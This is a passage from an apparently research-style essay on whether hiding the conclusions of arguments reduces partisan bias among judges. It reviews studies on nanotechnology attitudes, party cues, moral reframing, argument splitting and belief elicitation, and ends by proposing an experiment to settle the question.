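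The researchers also measured people's worldviews. Individualists prize free markets and dislike interference with them, while communitarians are more willing to restrain business for the common good. The table gives average scores on a four-point scale, where a higher score means a more favourable view of nanotechnology:

| Group | Without the paragraphs | With the paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Individualists | 2.62 | 2.73 |
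| Communitarians | 2.70 | 2.54 |
| Conservatives | 2.66 | 2.71 |
| Liberals | 2.78 | 2.62 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |

The paragraphs did not change the overall average but divided people by worldview. Communitarians were 0.08 points more favourable than individualists without the information and 0.19 points less favourable with it. If masked arguments work in the same way, a judge could start with no stake in an unfamiliar question and acquire one by reading the premises.

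Although nanotechnology was new, the paragraphs touched on old disputes about business, pollution and regulation. A later experiment by the same group supports this explanation. When the text emphasised consumer goods, individualists saw greater benefits, while egalitarians and communitarians saw greater risks. When it emphasised using nanotechnology to monitor pollution, the pattern reversed. An editor's choice of which premises to keep in a masked argument may therefore also determine which old dispute the judge thinks of.

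The journal version, *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), calls the results "strong evidence", which seems overstated for gaps of less than a fifth of a point. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction and so reach statistical significance more easily. Of the people who read nothing, 89% already had an opinion about whether the benefits outweighed the risks, and their emotional reaction to nanotechnology predicted that opinion better than anything else the researchers measured. So people can have leanings on a subject they know almost nothing about. Participants rated a technology rather than an argument, and the follow-up studies came from the same research group, so they are not an independent replication.

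### Judging a new policy on its content

The experiments in *Party over policy* seem more encouraging for masking. Students who felt strongly about welfare read what looked like a newspaper report on a proposed state programme. The generous version paid a family with one child almost $800 a month for up to eight years, and the stringent version paid $250 a month for a year and a half.

When the report did not mention parties, liberal students rated their support for the generous programme at 4.75 on a seven-point scale and for the stringent one at 3.31. When told that Democrats backed the stringent programme and Republicans the generous one, they preferred the stringent programme, 5.00 to 3.20. In another experiment, which used slightly altered versions of both programmes, conservatives preferred the stringent one without party labels (4.71 to 3.00) and the generous one when Republicans backed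 it (5.00 to 3.57). The samples were small, with 54 liberals and 31 conservatives.

Hiding the parties' positions thus let students respond to the policy. But liberals and conservatives still disagreed, because they could tell from the benefits which programme suited their politics. When 39 other students saw the altered versions side by side, 35 correctly identified the generous one. Although the programme was unfamiliar, the students already knew the dispute about welfare. Hiding the parties' positions removed the influence of party loyalty but not the influence of people's own beliefs, which masked judging is supposed to remove.

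Some policies are harder to identify as liberal or conservative. Of the three that Chong and Mullinix (2019) asked Americans about, both Democrats and Republicans could easily tell that cutting unemployment benefits was conservative. But Democrats had trouble telling whether raising revenue from sales taxes or from income taxes was the more liberal option, and Republicans had similar trouble with preschool funding. When people had this trouble, they tended to support whichever option their party endorsed.

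One fact was enough to weaken this protection. Democrats followed their party to either side of the tax question until the researchers told them that sales taxes are regressive, meaning that they take a larger share of income from poorer people. After that, they paid more attention to the policy. An argument for relying on income tax would very probably include that fact as a premise, so a judge who didn't know it would often learn it from the masked argument.

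Belief bias can affect a rating only if the judge can infer which option an argument supports and knows which option suits their own values or party. Judges can easily tell that the hospital argument supports a lottery, but few could say which option their party would favour. A premise about who gains and who loses can reveal both. If the hospital argument went on to say that waiting time favours rich neighbourhoods over poor ones, some judges might begin to care about the answer.

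In *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information on party cue influence*, Tappin and McKay (2026) report two large experiments in which giving people information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, but getting them to think harder did not. So there is little reason to expect that telling judges to concentrate would protect them from a suspected party label. According to a summary, NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), the size of the effect varied by issue, and some people may use the details of a policy only to work out which position fits their social group, as they might use a party label.

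The party labels used in laboratory studies may also exaggerate the benefit of hiding a party. The welfare report in *Party over policy* originally said that 95% of one party and 10% of the other supported the programme. Skytte instead tested 70 real news articles about political proposals, with and without their references to parties, on 12,177 Americans. The references mostly had modest effects on opinion. Readers may have already known the parties' positions or inferred them from the rest of the article, or they may have cared more about the proposal.

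### Hiding a side that judges care about

Masking would be most useful if it could hide which side an argument supports from people who care about the issue. There are several ways to try this, and each has drawbacks.

One way to hide the verdict is to have judges rate long technical premises that are several steps away from it. An argument about assisted dying might depend on whether a foreign country's records undercount assisted deaths because doctors file their forms late. A committed campaigner could assess the statistics without knowing whether a higher count helps supporters or opponents. But the judges wouldn't have rated the step from the corrected count to a change in the law, where much of the moral disagreement lies. The judges best qualified to check the statistics would probably also be the most likely to know which campaign uses them, since prior knowledge helps people infer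 an unstated conclusion.

Another is to argue for a position using values associated with the other side, a technique called moral reframing. Stanford News (2015) describes experiments by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer in which messages were more persuasive when they fitted the audience's values. Conservatives, for example, found an argument for same-sex marriage more persuasive when it called same-sex couples "proud and patriotic Americans" than when it appealed to fairness and equality (quoted in Kodapanakkal et al., *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes*). Willer says that people asked for a moral argument tend to give the one they believe in. The values in an argument are therefore usually a fair clue to its side, and a writer who borrows the other side's values can mislead a judge who relies on that clue.

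Some indirect evidence suggests that readers make this mistake about the speaker. *The Puzzle of Moral Foundations Theory*, a set of lecture notes, quotes a conjecture by Fielding and colleagues that reframed environmental messages worked because conservatives "simply presumed that the message came from a Republican source". The notes also describe an experiment by Hurst and Stern in which messages written to fit conservative values rarely changed conservatives' attitudes if the source was identified as liberal. We would expect this result if reframing works by misleading readers about who is speaking, but nobody has tested the conjecture directly. The conjecture also concerns a hidden speaker, not a hidden verdict, since readers could see what the messages supported.

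Borrowing opponents' values may not be enough to hide a verdict. In the earlier invented example, the direction of the premises multiplied the odds of legalisation by 3, the wording by 2 and the values by 1.5, so the judge was 90% sure. If the writer used opponents' values instead, and these were equally strong evidence against legalisation, the odds would be 3 × 2 ÷ 1.5 = 4 to 1, or 80%. Also making the wording neutral would lower this to 67%. For wrong guesses to outnumber right ones, the borrowed values would have to be a stronger clue than the premises, but describing gay couples as patriotic doesn't make an argument sound opposed to letting them marry.

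Reframing may also replace one bias with another. *Predicting Bias in the Evaluation of Unlabeled Political Arguments* found that people rated an argument as stronger when its values were closer to their own. A conservative judge might therefore overrate a patriotic argument for same-sex marriage without guessing its side. Kodapanakkal et al. found that moral frames can make people see an issue in more moral terms, which could increase the stake that masking is meant to neutralise. Some writers would also refuse to cooperate. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla, in *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, surveyed 249 people and found that opposition to the technique came from concerns about integrity. If an editor reframes the finished argument instead, the judge is rating an argument that the writer didn't make.

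A third approach is to split the argument so that no judge sees all of it. In 2020, Ought, a research organisation, tried this with arguments about film reviews. An expert read a whole review, wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and supported it with smaller claims and quotations. Another expert added quotations that counted against it. Some judges saw only one of the smaller claims and the quotations about it. Others saw the main claim and the smaller ones, and had to assume the smaller ones were true. The main claim passed only if every step passed.

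The results for 49 of these arguments were mixed. With settings chosen afterwards to fit the data, the method classified 69% of the claims correctly. It accepted 11 claims, 10 of which were true, but it rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. Three other settings gave accuracies between 55% and 67%. Judges who received a false claim often failed to notice that evidence was missing, and short quotations could not convey a point that a reviewer had made over several paragraphs. Requiring every step to pass also makes a sound argument more likely to be rejected the longer it is. If judges correctly pass each sound step 90% of the time, a sound argument with four steps passes only 66% of the time. The method also required many judgements, 1,552 for 49 arguments, or about 32 each.

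If an argument about assisted dying were split this way, one group could check whether drugs fail to relieve some patients' pain and another could check what the law allows, without either knowing the verdict. The last group would still need to see the verdict, because it must decide whether the premises support it. Splitting the argument therefore confines belief bias to one step but does not eliminate it. Ought's experiment cannot show how much bias this would prevent, because its judges had no stake in what a critic thought of a film. They guessed correctly about only 20 of 51 claims before seeing any evidence. Researchers could now cut the cost by giving each step to a fresh copy of a language model, but each copy might still favour the smaller claims that it would have rated as true before seeing any evidence.

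### When the judge knows the side

In a familiar dispute, an institution might do better to let judges see the verdict and then measure their bias with side-swapped pairs. For example, in one version of an invented report, 60% of 2,000 surveyed doctors thought that legal assisted dying had increased patients' trust in them, and in the other version, 60% thought it had reduced trust. If neutral judges rate the two versions alike and a supporter of legalisation rates them 4.5 and 3.3, the 1.2-point difference estimates that supporter's bias. The institution could then subtract 0.6 points from the supporter's ratings of other arguments for legalisation and add 0.6 to their ratings of arguments against it.

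*Party over policy* applies the same logic when it swaps the parties' positions, and so do the 2,947 minimal pairs, versions that differ as little as possible, that Zahraei and colleagues built to expose language models' preferences. One pair per judge would give a very noisy estimate, so each judge would have to rate several, and judges who notice the pattern may start rating both versions alike to be consistent. Writing equally good versions is also hard. A supporter may have sound reasons to find one survey result more surprising than the other, and the correction would count this as bias.

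The institution could instead ask judges to predict what other people would say. *Reducing annotator bias by belief elicitation* (Jakobsen, Bjerre-Nielsen and Böhm, 2024) reports two experiments with a total of 1,590 Democrats and Republicans, who rated whether short statements about subjects such as abortion and gun control counted as arguments, from 0 (definitely not) to 1 (definitely). In the larger experiment, participants then predicted the average rating of a group that was half Democrats and half Republicans.

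The gap between the two parties' median answers fell from 0.15 to 0.02 for statements on the Democratic side and from 0.14 to 0.01 for statements on the Republican side. Offering a bonus for accurate predictions made no notable difference. When fewer than 19 people rated each statement, their predictions were closer to the whole sample's average judgement than their own answers were. When the raters all came from one party, predictions were still closer in larger panels.

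Predictions also made real differences look smaller. Participants overestimated how biased Republicans would be against the Democratic statements, so they predicted an average of about 0.57 for these statements when the true average was about 0.67. On average, their own answers put the Democratic statements 0.17 above the Republican ones, but their predictions put them only 0.08 above. An institution that used predictions to rank essays would therefore get less partisan ratings but also smaller differences between the essays. Jakobsen and colleagues used only statements that had divided the parties in a pilot study. Their participants also decided whether each statement was an argument, which is a different task from rating how good an argument is.

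### An experiment that would settle the question

There seems to be no published experiment that hides the conclusions of moral arguments, asks partisans to rate what is left, and records what they think the conclusions were. *Predicting Bias in the Evaluation of Unlabeled Political Arguments* comes close, but its result could arise either because readers inferred a side they liked or because they liked the values in the arguments, regardless of side. Recording readers' guesses about the conclusions would help separate these explanations.

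A decisive experiment would have to vary familiarity and stake separately, because unfamiliar questions usually have low stakes. Researchers could do this by borrowing the method of *Party over policy*. They would use side-swapped pairs of arguments on three kinds of question:

- a familiar question on which judges have a stake, such as assisted dying
- an unfamiliar question on which they have little or none, such as the hospital tie
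- the same unfamiliar question, after judges have read that their party supports one of the options, chosen at random

For each kind of question, half of the judges would see the conclusions and half would see masked versions. The judges would state their own views a week earlier, among questions on other subjects. Afterwards, the researchers would explain that they had invented the parties' positions. Separate groups of committed partisans from both sides would guess which side masked and complete arguments supported. For the third kind of question, these partisans would first read about the party's position.

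If judges had a party to support on the hospital question, and masking removed much of their bias there but little of it on assisted dying, that would be good evidence that unfamiliarity helps masking work. If the bias on the hospital question survived and partisans could tell which side the masked arguments supported, the premises would have revealed the side even though the subject was unfamiliar. If judges showed bias on the hospital question only after learning their party's position, then masking usually seems to work on unfamiliar questions because judges have little stake in the answer.

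The experiment would have to be large. If the gap between congenial and uncongenial arguments has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across judges, an 80% chance of detecting a 0.4-point effect of masking on one kind of question would require about 220 judges with the mask and 220 without. Detecting a difference of the same size between masking's effects on two kinds of question would require about 440 judges per group, or about 2,600 for all six groups. Each pair should also come in a strong and a weak version, because the mask might reduce bias only by making it harder for judges to tell good arguments from bad ones.
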